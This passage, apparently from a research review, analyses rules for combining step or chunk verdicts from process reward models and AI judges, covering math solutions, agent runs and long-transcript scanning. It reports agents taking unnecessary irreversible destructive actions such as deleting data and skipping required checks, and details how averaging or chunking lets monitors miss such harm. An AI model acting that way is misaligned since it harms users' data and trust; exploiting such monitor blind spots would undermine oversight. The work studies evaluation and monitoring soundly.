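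Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain correlated with this distance (−0.625) about as strongly as with length (−0.608). The data can't show whether the judge fails on long solutions because one flagged step is enough to reject a solution or because the judge saw too few long solutions in training. A developer could find out by training the judge on checks that match the test lengths.

The step labels are another possible cause. People labeled the mathematics steps, but Llama-3.1-70B labeled those for the 14 subjects. It was told to find the first bad step, and "bad" included off-topic steps and correct steps that were hard to verify. A PRM trained on these labels learns a stricter standard than whether the final answer is right, and longer solutions have more steps that can fail it. Some of the apparent false fails may therefore reflect this difference in standards. The discriminative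 PRM was also very sensitive to label noise when the team randomly changed some of the human labels for mathematics.

### False fails from easy to hard mathematics

ProcessBench allows a more direct measurement because it reports accuracy separately for error-free and flawed solutions. A judge gets credit on an error-free solution only if it flags no step. One minus the accuracy on error-free solutions is therefore the false-fail rate of the any-failure rule, where a "good" solution is one in which every step is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the benchmark this way, counting the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and a solution with no such step as correct.

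The next table gives false-fail rates for the six PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2024, with the average number of steps in the error-free solutions. The last column is calculated from the GSM8K rate using the formula for independent errors, and shows what the false-fail rate on OlympiadBench would be if only the average length had changed.

| PRM | GSM8K (5.1 steps) | MATH (6.0) | Omni-MATH (7.4) | OlympiadBench (8.7) | OlympiadBench, from length alone |
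|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 4.7% | 9.9% | 13.7% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Math-Shepherd | 8.3% | 18.0% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 13.7% |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | 1.0% | 27.8% | 54.8% | 56.9% | 1.7% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | 1.6% | 20.0% | 48.1% | 49.0% | 2.7% |
| Skywork 7B | 17.1% | 30.8% | 58.1% | 68.1% | 27.4% |
| Skywork 1.5B | 28.5% | 34.7% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 43.6% |

False fails rise steeply from the easiest problems to the hardest for every PRM except the one trained on human labels, whose false fails rise moderately. But length alone explains at most about two fifths of the rise between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and almost none of it for the two RLHFlow judges. The rest must come from a higher false-alarm rate on each step. The per-step rate implied by these figures rises from 3.6% to 12.3% for Skywork 7B and from 0.9% to 1.6% for the PRM trained on human labels.

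These results contradict the simplifying assumption that a judge is equally accurate on all trajectories. A developer who measured the per-step false-alarm rate on easy problems and used it in the formula to predict results on hard ones would be far too optimistic. Even the best of these PRMs, with a per-step false-alarm rate of 1.6%, would reject more than half of error-free 50-step solutions if errors were independent. ProcessBench has too few long solutions to confirm that figure, since only 8.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions have 15 steps or more.

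Comparing OlympiadBench with Omni-MATH helps a little to separate length from difficulty. Omni-MATH is harder, as measured by the share of right answers that contain errors, but its error-free solutions are 1.3 steps shorter on average. Five of the six PRMs had fewer false fails on Omni-MATH. The benchmark also covers 19 language models that read the whole solution and name the first mistake, and 15 of these had more false fails on Omni-MATH.

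This would be expected if length matters more for judges that score each step separately and difficulty matters more for judges that read the whole solution. However, the difference is about two points or less for four of the six PRMs, which could easily be chance. Only Skywork 7B's ten-point gap is large enough to take seriously, and even that could have another cause, because the two sets of problems differ in more than length and difficulty.

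The Skywork judges' trouble comes partly from the threshold that turns their scores into pass-or-fail verdicts. The team chose the threshold that gave the best results on GSM8K, where solutions are short and easy, and used it on every dataset. With a threshold chosen for OlympiadBench, where solutions are longer and harder, the 7B judge's false-fail rate on that set fell from 68.1% to 51.9%, and it located slightly more errors. This improvement is a best case, because the team chose the new threshold on the same problems it used for the test.

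### Finding the first error

On flawed solutions, ProcessBench gives a judge credit only for identifying the first wrong step. A judge that flags a different step still rejects the solution, so low accuracy on these solutions doesn't necessarily mean a high false-pass rate.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 32.4% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 14.2% |
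| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, human labels | 53.1% | 48.0% | 35.7% | 29.8% |
| o1-mini, reading the whole solution | 88.9% | 83.5% | 80.2% | 74.8% |

Accuracy falls from left to right for all three judges, but length is probably not the main reason. Most first errors occur within the first six steps, even on the two hardest sets, so the judge has to accept only a few correct steps before it reaches the first error.

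If three good steps come before the error in an OlympiadBench solution, the PRM trained on human labels, with a per-step false-alarm rate of 1.6%, would clear all three about 95% of the time. It locates 35.7% of first errors overall, so it must catch only about 37% of the errors it reaches. Its main weakness is therefore missing wrong steps. Skywork 7B also misses wrong steps, but it flags too many good ones as well. At its false-alarm rate of 12.3%, it would clear the three good steps only about two thirds of the time.

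The results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, suggest that a better judge reduces both kinds of error. Its false-fail rate was between 2.1% and 8.3% on all four sets. It also located far more errors than any of the PRMs, although it was not trained on step labels for this task and was only prompted to find the first mistake in the solution.

### The same problem with one step fewer

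In StrictPRMBench, Zheng deleted single steps from solutions to change their length without changing the problem, which removes the effect of difficulty. The choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of PRM and problem set, and 11 of the differences were statistically significant after correcting for the 14 comparisons.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on difficulty. Zheng split the competition problems by their five official difficulty levels and kept only cases where both rules had originally chosen a correct answer. The gap between the rules ranged from 6.9 to 11.5 points across the levels, with no steady rise or fall. This is the clearest evidence that the product rule responds to the number of steps itself, not just to something correlated with it.

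Zheng compared deleting necessary steps, which left a gap in the argument, with deleting redundant ones. Deleting a necessary step raised the product less often in all 14 combinations. For the Math-Shepherd PRM on grade-school problems, the difference was 41 percentage points. This suggests that the PRMs detect some of the gaps and lower the scores of the remaining steps.

On the unedited candidates, the two rules were almost equally accurate with the PRM from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. The product led by three problems on the competition set, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, so it may still have a small real advantage. Qwen ranks solutions by the product.

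Despite their similar totals, the two rules chose different solutions for 121 of the 500 grade-school problems and 216 of the 500 competition problems. In most of these cases, both choices had the right answer. People who compared such pairs from unedited pools mostly had no preference, and neither solution got a majority in 374 of 420 cases. For best-of-N selection among ordinary candidates, then, the product's sensitivity to length seems to change which solution wins without doing much harm.

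### Longer steps instead of more steps

A solution can also get longer because its steps contain more words. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs tend to give a wordier version of the same step a higher score. They made the wordier versions either by repeating the step's text or by asking a language model to rewrite it at greater length without changing its meaning. People checked 300 of the rewritten passages and found that 95.3% kept the original meaning.

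No common combining rule can remove this bias, because it is already in the step scores. Suppose padding raises the score of every step in a ten-step solution from 0.90 to 0.93. The minimum, the mean, the geometric mean and the last step all rise to 0.93, and the product rises from 0.35 to 0.48. The geometric mean corrects for the number of steps but not for the number of words in each. The product also falls with each added step, so under that rule solutions with a few long steps score higher than equally good ones with many short steps.

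To measure the effect on selection, the team gave PRMs 16 solutions per question, of which eight were originals and eight were padded copies, and scored each solution by its minimum. They then corrected the step scores with a formula:

corrected score = r × s − c × s − α × ℓ

Here r is the PRM's score for the step, ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and s is the output of a second, smaller model trained to track length. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction. The first two terms equal (r − c) × s. At c = 1.1, a setting that worked well overall, r − c is always negative, so the corrected score falls as s rises.

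The table shows results on 500 competition problems, with solutions from three generators. The PRM in each row was trained on human labels, starting from the same base model.

| Solution generator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 49.2% | 556 tokens | 313 tokens |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 85.2% | 90.4% | 1,051 tokens | 755 tokens |
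| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.6% | 91.6% | 954 tokens | 646 tokens |

Much of the drop in length could come from choosing an original over its padded copy, which doesn't affect accuracy because both have the same answer. The gains in accuracy must come from choosing different solutions, so the uncorrected PRM seems to have scored some wordy wrong solutions above concise right ones. Retraining the PRM doesn't explain all of the gains, since a version that left the PRM unchanged still reached 48.0% with the Llama solutions.

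The correction didn't always help, and it lowered EurusPRM's accuracy from 43.2% to 42.0% on solutions from a smaller model, MetaMath-Mistral-7B. A plain length penalty left accuracy on the Llama solutions at 44.8%. Within the full method, making the penalty a thousand times stronger reduced accuracy from 49.2% to 38.8%. Some steps are long because they contain necessary reasoning.

The corrected scores also limit which combining rules can be used. The minimum still works because it needs only the order of the scores. But at c = 1.1 the scores are negative, so they are no longer probabilities, and multiplying them makes no sense. Their product would be positive for ten steps and negative for eleven, however good the steps are. To use the product or the geometric mean, a developer would first have to convert the corrected scores back to a scale between 0 and 1.

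## Does one bad step make an agent's run a failure?

One invalid step invalidates a proof, but an agent that breaks a program at step 12 can repair it at step 15. Whether its run counts as good depends on which question the verdict is meant to answer. A user might want to know whether the agent completed the task, worked in an acceptable way, or did any harm. The answers can differ for the same run, and the questions call for different combining rules.

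### Success, process and harm

In Mohammadi's simulated customer-support desk, an agent can refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the website requires a login. The table compares these runs with the one in which an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

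| Run | Task done? | Sound process? | Free of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, eligibility unchecked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right product, blocked by a login | No | Yes | Yes |
| Project built, experiment deleted | Yes | Debatable | No |

Task success depends on the final state, so a wrong step matters only if its effects last. A run can also fail without any wrong step, because the agent left something out. A rule that only combines "right" and "wrong" labels for each step therefore can't always give the correct verdict. Scoring each step by the chance that the run will eventually succeed works better, with the last step's score used as the verdict (the last-step rule).

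If the verdict is about whether the process was sound, any-failure is the right rule when every step must be acceptable. The mean is more suitable if a needless search is only a blemish. If the verdict is about harm, any-failure is the natural rule, because one irreversible action is enough to make the run harmful and no later step can make up for it. But the scores must then measure harm, because a step can be a sensible way to complete the task and still destroy something.

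### Perfect step labels, poor verdicts

The best evidence on how steps relate to success comes from TRAVERSE, a benchmark by Rahman and colleagues. People marked the first wrong step, if any, in each of its 2,518 runs. A step counted as wrong if it was a decision that changed something, was mistaken given the evidence the agent had at the time, and took the run off any path to a solution. Two annotators worked independently and agreed fairly well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 on whether a run had a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

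Annotators marked at least one step as wrong in 1,126 runs, and the agent still solved the task in 343 of them (30.5%). Of the 1,371 runs that failed the task, 588 (43%) had no step marked wrong. These counts show how well the any-failure rule would predict task success if a judge agreed with the human labels on every step.

| Type of task | Solved runs it would fail | Failed runs it would pass | Gap between failure rates of failed and solved runs |
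|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 44% | 50% | 6 points |
| Terminal tasks | 23% | 43% | 34 points |
| Bioinformatics | 4% | 28% | 68 points |
| All | 30% | 43% | 27 points |

On software repairs, even this ideal judge would reject 50% of the failed runs and 44% of the solved ones, so its verdict would be almost useless for telling the two apart. Better step judgments can't fix this, because the rule checks whether a run contains a bad step rather than whether it succeeds.

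The difference between task types comes largely from how often agents recover from mistakes. Agents solved 72% of the software repairs in which they had made a mistake, but only 19% of the terminal tasks in which they had made one. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because a failing test or an error message exposes a bug and a passing test confirms the repair. In both task types, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. The team calls its recovery findings "directional" because they come from smaller samples.

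Rahman and colleagues describe the 588 unexplained failures as diffuse, meaning that problems built up over several weak decisions. Some may instead be omissions. The paper's definition covers only decisions that change something, so an agent that never runs a necessary check may not have a wrong step. Either way, every step in these runs is labeled "correct", so the minimum, the product and both kinds of mean give a perfect score. The mean could catch a diffuse failure only if the judge gave graded scores, such as 0.87 for a weak step instead of 1.

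### One mistake leads to another

Wrong steps cluster. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Runs with at least one mistake averaged 2.8 wrong steps out of roughly 28 in software repair, and 7.5 out of roughly 35 in terminal tasks.

This helps the mean rule, which is weak when only one step is bad. Suppose again that good steps score 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, with noise of 0.1. In a 28-step run, one bad step puts the mean 1.3 standard deviations below that of a good run, while 2.8 bad steps put it 3.7 below. With 7.5 bad steps out of 35, the gap is 8.9 standard deviations. The counts of 2.8 and 7.5 are averages, and a run with only one bad step is as hard to catch as before.

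The mean also penalizes a slip that the agent quickly repairs less than a long series of errors. With a pass threshold of 0.8, the typical faulty software run passes with 0.83 and the typical faulty terminal run fails with 0.75. This roughly fits their recovery rates, which are 72% for software and 19% for terminal runs, so the mean may be a better guide to task success than the minimum, which is 0.2 in both cases. But averages for two types of task can't establish this for individual runs.

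When errors cluster in a run, the any-failure and minimum rules have more chances to catch it. But many later errors follow from an earlier one, so the judge's misses are probably correlated. Two language-model judges classified the mistakes, and the share they labeled as new errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to about 39% in the last.

The product counts the original fault again at each later step that inherits it. Applying an average error rate to every step is also misleading. If each step of a terminal run had a 5.3% chance of being the first mistake, only about 18% of 31-step runs would be free of mistakes, but 55% of the terminal runs were. Differences in length explain some of this gap, but mistakes also concentrate in certain runs.

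A last-step rule, which judges only the final action, would be the worst at finding failures. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, annotators labelled the final step correct. The agent had typically spoiled the run earlier, then ended with an action that looked reasonable.

### Harm in successful runs

Rahman and colleagues also searched every run for unsafe actions, using keywords to find candidates and a language model to assess them. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Most involved overwriting files or deleting data and databases. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action.

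Of the unsafe actions, 54% were on steps that people had labelled correct. An any-failure rule applied to correctness scores would therefore miss many of them, even if every score were accurate. A developer who cares about harm has to have the judge score it separately at every step.

Because unsafe actions are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. The software and terminal runs contain about 75,000 steps. A judge with a per-step false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 75 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all 65 unsafe actions. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the flags, but less so if each flag automatically fails a run.

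### How six judges did on long runs

Rahman and colleagues' test of judges, published in September 2026, covered six models and all three types of task. They counted a run as faulty if people had marked any step in it as wrong, even if the agent later solved the task. The human labels therefore follow the any-failure rule, as the judges' verdicts do. The table gives error rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

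| Judge | Software repair: false fails / false passes | Terminal tasks: false fails / false passes | Bioinformatics: false fails / false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% / 18% | 80% / 2% | 11% / 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% / 29% | 70% / 3% | 23% / 18% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% / 38% | 58% / 7% | 6% / 37% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 55% / 26% | 62% / 16% | 19% / 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39% / 34% | 72% / 8% | 23% / 32% |
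| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% / 68% | 51% / 8% | 0% / 42% |

The direction of a judge's bias depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 missed most faulty software runs but wrongly failed half of the clean terminal runs. All six judges flagged too many terminal runs, while on bioinformatics tasks all except Gemini 3.1 Pro missed faults more often than they raised false alarms. Correcting a judge for bias measured on one type of task could therefore make its verdicts worse on another.

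Length may explain part of this, because clean bioinformatics runs averaged only 7 steps. But it can't explain why the judges were much harsher on terminal runs than on software runs, since the clean terminal runs were slightly shorter, at 31 steps compared with 36. Perhaps the judges counted ordinary trial and error at the command line as mistakes.

The F1 scores make the judges look better than they are. On terminal tasks, the best judge scored 88.2%, but 75% of those runs were faulty, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7%. On software repairs, flagging every run would score 67.5%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 69.9%. The judges were clearly useful only on the short bioinformatics runs, where they scored between 66% and 80%, compared with 54% for flagging every run.

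Judges also often named the wrong step in runs they correctly flagged as faulty. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the faulty software runs but named the right step in only 22%, and a step within three of it in 49%. No judge named the exact step in more than a third of faulty software or terminal runs. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

### Checking the steps or the reply

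In Mohammadi's tests, the same 14-billion-parameter model judged each run twice, once from only the request and reply and once by checking every step. Some faults led to the wrong refund or escalation, while others, such as the unchecked refund, broke the procedure but still led to the correct outcome.

| Judge | Clean runs flagged | Faults with a wrong outcome flagged | Faults with a correct outcome flagged |
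|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | 33% | 84% | 45% |
| Every step | 0% | 98% | 77% |

Little of the reply-only judge's 45% flag rate reflects real detection, because it also flagged 40% of the matching clean runs. A judge that sees only the outcome can't tell whether the agent followed a procedure if skipping it leaves no trace in the outcome.

The step-checking judge often missed invented promises. Mohammadi added one to an otherwise correct reply in each of 50 runs. The judge caught all eight voucher offers but only one of the other 42 promises. It focused so heavily on the procedure that it rarely compared the reply with the evidence, although it had been given the reply. The any-failure rule can't catch a fault if the judge never properly checks the part of the run that contains it.

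The advantage of checking steps was also smaller on natural mistakes. Mohammadi let a model handle 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs, all of which ended too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 but also 18 of the other 47. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the seven faulty runs it passed, each step was fine, but the agent looked up the order and then replied as if it had settled the matter, without taking the necessary next step.

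A strict standard for the process creates the opposite problem by failing acceptable runs. A rule that required tools in a fixed order caught all 50 injected faults of one type, with no false alarms on scripted runs. On the natural runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the checker had passed. Real agents take acceptable routes that the standard doesn't include, and an any-failure rule fails a run for even one such departure.

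### Averages weighted by relevance and time

Ding (2026), in *ADARUBRIC*, offers a choice of rules for agent runs. A language model first writes about five criteria for the task, such as choosing the right tool or recovering from errors. A judge then scores each step from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gives a confidence between 0 and 1, which is low if the step has little to do with that criterion. The default rule is a weighted mean:

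score = Σ(sₖ × cₖ × wₖ) / Σwₖ

Here sₖ is the score of step k, cₖ is the confidence, and wₖ is a weight that grows over the run. By default, the last step counts 1.65 times as much as the first. The alternatives are the geometric mean and the minimum, which Ding recommends for safety-critical tasks. The final score is then a weighted sum over the criteria.

In the weighted mean as printed, confidence reduces a step's contribution to the numerator but not to the denominator, so an irrelevant step lowers the score instead of dropping out. For example, two steps with equal weights, perfect scores of 5 and confidences of 1 and 0.2 give 3. Dividing by the total confidence, as Ding's mathematical justification does, would give 5. Under the printed formula, a longer run with more irrelevant steps gets a lower score even if the agent did nothing wrong.

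Ding compared the scores with human rankings on three sets of agent tasks. The correlations were 0.74, 0.70 and 0.72 for the weighted mean, and 0.76, 0.71 and 0.74 for the geometric mean. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of about 0.02, so the differences are weak evidence for the geometric mean. Ding reports no result for the minimum, so this comparison can't show whether it suits safety-critical tasks.

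Giving later steps somewhat more weight seemed to help. On web tasks, the correlation for a version with an added filter rose from 0.71 with equal weights to 0.79 with the default setting, then fell to 0.72 when the last step counted about seven times as much as the first. But in *Grounding the Score*, weighting later steps more gave the worst results. The difference makes sense if an agent's late actions often show whether it finished the task or repaired a mistake.

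The added filter is an any-failure rule over criteria instead of steps. In Ding's example, a run scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted total of 3.8 is above the threshold of 3.5, but the filter rejects it because the reasoning score is below 3. The number of criteria stays at about five however long the run is, so false fails don't build up with length at this stage. However, averaging over steps can still hide a bad step before the filter is applied. In a sample of 50 disagreements between the method and people on web tasks, 32% arose because the method gave too much credit for partial completion.

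### A model in place of a formula

In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) let a model combine the step judgments. Their method, CRATE, evaluates agents that operate phones. A judge looks at the screen before each action and writes a short note on what is relevant and what the action should do. It then reads all the notes along with the final screen, lists the conditions in the user's request, and passes the run only if there is clear evidence that each one was met.

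This is also an any-failure rule, but it applies to the task's conditions rather than the agent's steps. A wrong tap doesn't matter if the agent later meets the condition, and an omission counts because it leaves a condition unmet. The approach therefore suits task success better than an any-failure rule over steps. However, the reader decides how to use the notes, so the approach's errors are harder to predict than a formula's.

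The team tested variants using 62 runs on a real phone, of which 24 succeeded and 38 failed. The table shows the number of wrong verdicts, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-VL: false fails / false passes | GPT-4o: false fails / false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Step notes and final screen | 2 / 8 | 5 / 7 |
| All screens and actions at once | 0 / 26 | 5 / 8 |
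| Final screen only | 9 / 2 | 13 / 1 |

The final screen alone often lacked evidence of success, so both judges marked many successful runs as failures. Step notes made Qwen2.5-VL's verdicts much better than when it read everything at once and passed most failed runs. For GPT-4o, the notes changed the total by only one verdict. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and judges that are better at reading long inputs may gain little from the notes.

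CRATE-S, a version for safety, checks whether any step shows a verifiable risk. With Qwen2.5-VL, it wrongly flagged 25% of 102 safe runs and missed 33% of 102 unsafe ones. With GPT-4o, it wrongly flagged 67% and missed 10%. The judge also labels each step as risky or not, but Yang and colleagues don't report how well a plain any-failure rule over those labels would do.

They do report results for OS-Sentinel, an earlier method that flags a run if either a rule-based check or a language model finds a risk. The rule-based check caught 57% of unsafe runs and the GPT-4o judge caught 52%. If their misses were independent, the combination would catch 79.3%, and it caught 79.4%. Its false-fail rate was 56%, close to the 59% expected if false alarms were independent. Assuming independence therefore predicted both rates quite well for these two very different detectors.

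### Separate scores for separate questions

Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier, which judges agents that use websites, gives each run a process score and a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome instead of a single combined verdict. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earns on a list of criteria, so it works like a weighted mean. The agent doesn't lose points for obstacles outside its control, and the criteria are meant to be independent so that it doesn't lose points repeatedly for one early error.

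Scoring the outcome separately from the process is useful when an agent causes unrequested side effects, such as buying a warranty with a product. These almost always make the outcome a failure but only reduce the process score. If an otherwise perfect run lost 15% of the points for such a purchase, its process score would be 0.85, above the team's pass mark of 0.8.

On three benchmarks with two agents each, the pass rate was 8 to 24 percentage points higher for process than for outcome. The difference was largest for GPT-5 on WebTailBench, which passed 63.5% of runs on process and 39.9% on outcome. Switching from process to outcome can therefore cut a reported success rate by more than a third, even with the same agent and verifier.

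On 140 runs that experts had labelled for both outcome and process, the verifier's false-pass rate was 1% for outcome and 4% for process. Its false-fail rate was 32% for outcome and 24% for process. The false-pass rates are low partly because the verifier is strict.

*SeekJudge* also judges the run and its steps separately. It rates the whole run on seven scales, such as progress towards completion, and a small statistical model turns these ratings into a verdict. A verdict based only on the judge's step labels would be risky. On 5,634 human-labelled steps, the trained 9-billion-parameter judge found 33% of the wrong steps and, as inferred from its precision, flagged about 4% of the correct ones. If those false alarms were independent, the any-failure rule would fail about 56% of flawless 20-step runs.

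### Choosing among runs

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as the human annotators had. To choose the best of several runs, they rank the runs by the probability that Scout assigns to the whole run being correct, rather than using a formula to combine numerical step scores.

Choosing among runs with Scout solved 90.2% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Choosing from the same runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84.3%. On 500 software repairs, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 75.6% to 76.8% for single attempts by three agents. The gain over single attempts on Terminal-Bench is only seven or eight tasks, and most of Scout's training runs were also terminal tasks. But Scout also raised success on bioinformatics tasks, which were not in its training data,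 from 50.1% to 53.2%.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies applies the minimum, product and mean to the same judge's step scores on the same agent runs. Ding compares only two kinds of mean. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compares the maximum with other rules, but its scores come from a model's internal activations.

*ADAPTIVE-GROUP PROCESS REWARDS FOR GUI AGENTS* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a product with a sum, but for two scores of a single step. One score measures how well the agent carried out the step, and the other measures how much the surrounding group of steps helped with the task. The product classified 81.3% of steps correctly and the sum 76.9%. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, which was 0.4 for the main method. A product of two scores below 1 is always lower than their average, so the same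 threshold is stricter for the product.

Researchers already have the data to test these rules properly. The software and terminal runs in TRAVERSE have both human step labels and task outcomes, and the benchmark released with *SeekJudge* has human verdicts on both steps and runs. A team could score every step once with the same judge, apply each rule to those scores, and compare false fails and false passes at different run lengths. It would need to do this separately for whether the task succeeded and whether the process was sound, because the best rule for one could easily be bad for the other.

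## How should verdicts on chunks of a long transcript be combined?

A step is a unit of the agent's work, while a chunk is as much text as the judge reads in one call. A million-token transcript makes seven chunks for a judge that reads 160,000 tokens at a time, but only two for a judge that reads 800,000. If both judges raise a false alarm on 1% of clean chunks, the any-failure rule wrongly fails about 7% of clean transcripts with the first judge and 2% with the second, although the agent did the same work.

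Most chunks also contain nothing relevant to the question. If a transcript has 100 chunks and the agent deletes a database in only one of them, the mean harm score mostly reflects how the judge scores ordinary text.

### How Inspect Scout combines its answers

Inspect Scout, the package for scanning transcripts, has split long ones automatically since version 0.4.20, which Meridian Labs (2026) released in March 2026. It works in four stages:

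1. It collects the messages, leaves out system messages unless the user wants them, and numbers the rest.
2. If the messages exceed the judge's context window, it divides them into chunks that each fit within 80% of the window.
3. It sends the judge each chunk separately, with the same question.
4. It applies a combining rule, which it calls a reducer, to the answers.

The default prompt, printed in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, presents the text as a transcript and doesn't mention that it may be only part of one. The message numbers continue from chunk to chunk, so a judge given a chunk that starts at message 300 could guess that earlier messages are missing.

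The default rule depends on the type of answer, as Meridian Labs explains. The last column of the table below shows the combined result when the judge gives a bad answer for one of ten chunks and a harmless answer for the other nine.

| Type of answer | Default rule | Result with one bad answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Any | Yes |
| Number | Mean | Close to the harmless score |
| One label | Majority | The harmless label |
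| Several labels | Union | Includes the bad label |
| Several fields in a fixed structure | Last chunk | Bad only if the last chunk got the bad answer |
| Free text | A language model merges the answers | Depends on the model |

A "bad" verdict on one chunk affects the combined result in the same way whether it is correct or a false alarm. The "any" rule and the union keep both real faults and false alarms, while the mean and the majority nearly erase both.

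The default for structured answers, which keeps only the last chunk's values, is the easiest to overlook. One example in the documentation asks whether the environment was misconfigured and how many tool errors occurred, and collects both answers in one structure. If the misconfiguration shows up only in chunk 3 of 10, the combined answer to the first question is "no". It would be "yes" if the same question were asked on its own as a yes-or-no question.

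### One question, two opposite drifts

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent did anything harmful. They could have a judge label each chunk harmful or harmless, or have it score each chunk's harm from 0 to 10 and fail the transcript if the combined score is 5 or more. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless chunks as harmful, with errors independent across chunks, and that it scores harmless chunks 1 and the single harmful chunk 9.

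| Chunks | Yes or no: harmless transcripts that fail | Score: mean for a transcript with one harmful chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.1 |

The yes-or-no version fails harmless transcripts more often as they get longer. The scored version passes every harmful transcript of three or more chunks, even though the judge detected the harm each time.

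Majority and union rules for labels err in opposite directions. Under the majority rule, nine chunks labelled "harmless" outvote one labelled "harmful". If there are only two chunks and they disagree, the later label wins because ties go to the last result. The union rule keeps every label applied to any chunk, so false labels accumulate. If the judge chooses from ten labels and independently misapplies each one to 1% of chunks, a clean transcript of ten chunks has a 63% chance of getting at least one false label. The judge therefore needs a way to apply no label when a chunk contains nothing relevant. Version 0.4.20 added a "none" answer for questions that allow several labels.

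The mean is also the wrong rule for counts. If an agent made 12 tool errors over four chunks, the average is 3, but a judge with half the context window would need eight chunks, and the average would fall to 1.5. The right rule is a sum, which isn't among the built-in reducers that Meridian Labs lists, so the user has to write one.

Even for a quality that should be averaged, such as politeness, the mean of chunk scores can mislead because it gives every chunk the same weight. If a transcript is split into one chunk of 160,000 tokens and a remainder of 10,000, the remainder determines half the score.

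Users can avoid most of these problems by choosing the rule themselves. The maximum suits a harm score, and the minimum suits a quality score if one bad stretch should decide the verdict. Both drift in the same direction as "any". Users can also ask a language model to merge the answers. It reads the judge's explanation for each chunk, so it might recognise that chunk 5 explains an apparent fault in chunk 4, but it can't recover anything the judge left out.

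Scout doesn't combine results across sub-agents, the helpers a main agent delegates work to. If a user chooses to scan each agent separately, a session with one main agent and four sub-agents gives five results. Someone who investigates the session if any result is "yes" is applying the any-failure rule by hand, and the number of results depends on how often the agent delegates.

### What a chunk leaves out

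Some questions can't be answered from a single chunk. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise breaking long transcripts into smaller units, because judges often struggle with long inputs. But they left transcripts whole when they built a scanner for refusals. An agent may refuse at first and comply later, and they wanted to label that behavior a partial refusal. If each chunk were judged separately, the first would be labeled a refusal and the later ones would not. The "any" rule would then give a verdict of refusal and a majority vote over many chunks would give a verdict of no refusal, so both would miss the partial refusal.

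A chunk boundary can also create a false alarm. If a customer-support agent checks a customer's eligibility at the end of one chunk and issues the refund at the start of the next, the second chunk shows a refund without a check. The any-failure rule then fails a run in which the agent followed the procedure. The same problem can occur when a chunk ends with a broken program that the agent fixes in the next one.

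*MedSNIP* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of missing context in medical answers, not transcripts. Its judges checked either single claims or small groups of claims that depend on each other. A claim such as "Option B is the correct answer" means little on its own. For dependent claims, the F1 score for finding false ones was 0.273 with single claims and 0.399 with groups. Rewriting each claim to stand alone recovered only about a quarter of that gain. Repeating background facts at the start of each chunk might therefore help less than moving the boundary.

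### Detectors that pool scores over long inputs

The most direct evidence on combining rules for very long inputs comes from detectors that score tokens instead of chunks. Such a detector produces 900,000 scores for a 900,000-token prompt, while a judge that reads chunks might produce six. Scores for neighbouring tokens are also much more correlated than scores for neighbouring chunks. The experiments therefore indicate the direction of each rule's errors more reliably than their size.

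In Kramár and colleagues' tests of probes for cyberattack requests, the plain mean missed nearly all long attacks, while some maximum rules flagged a large share of harmless prompts. The team also tried several rules between these extremes, and the table gives their error rates on long prompts.

| Rule | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.0% | 87.9% |
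| Highest moving average, recent tokens weighted more | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Hard maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% |
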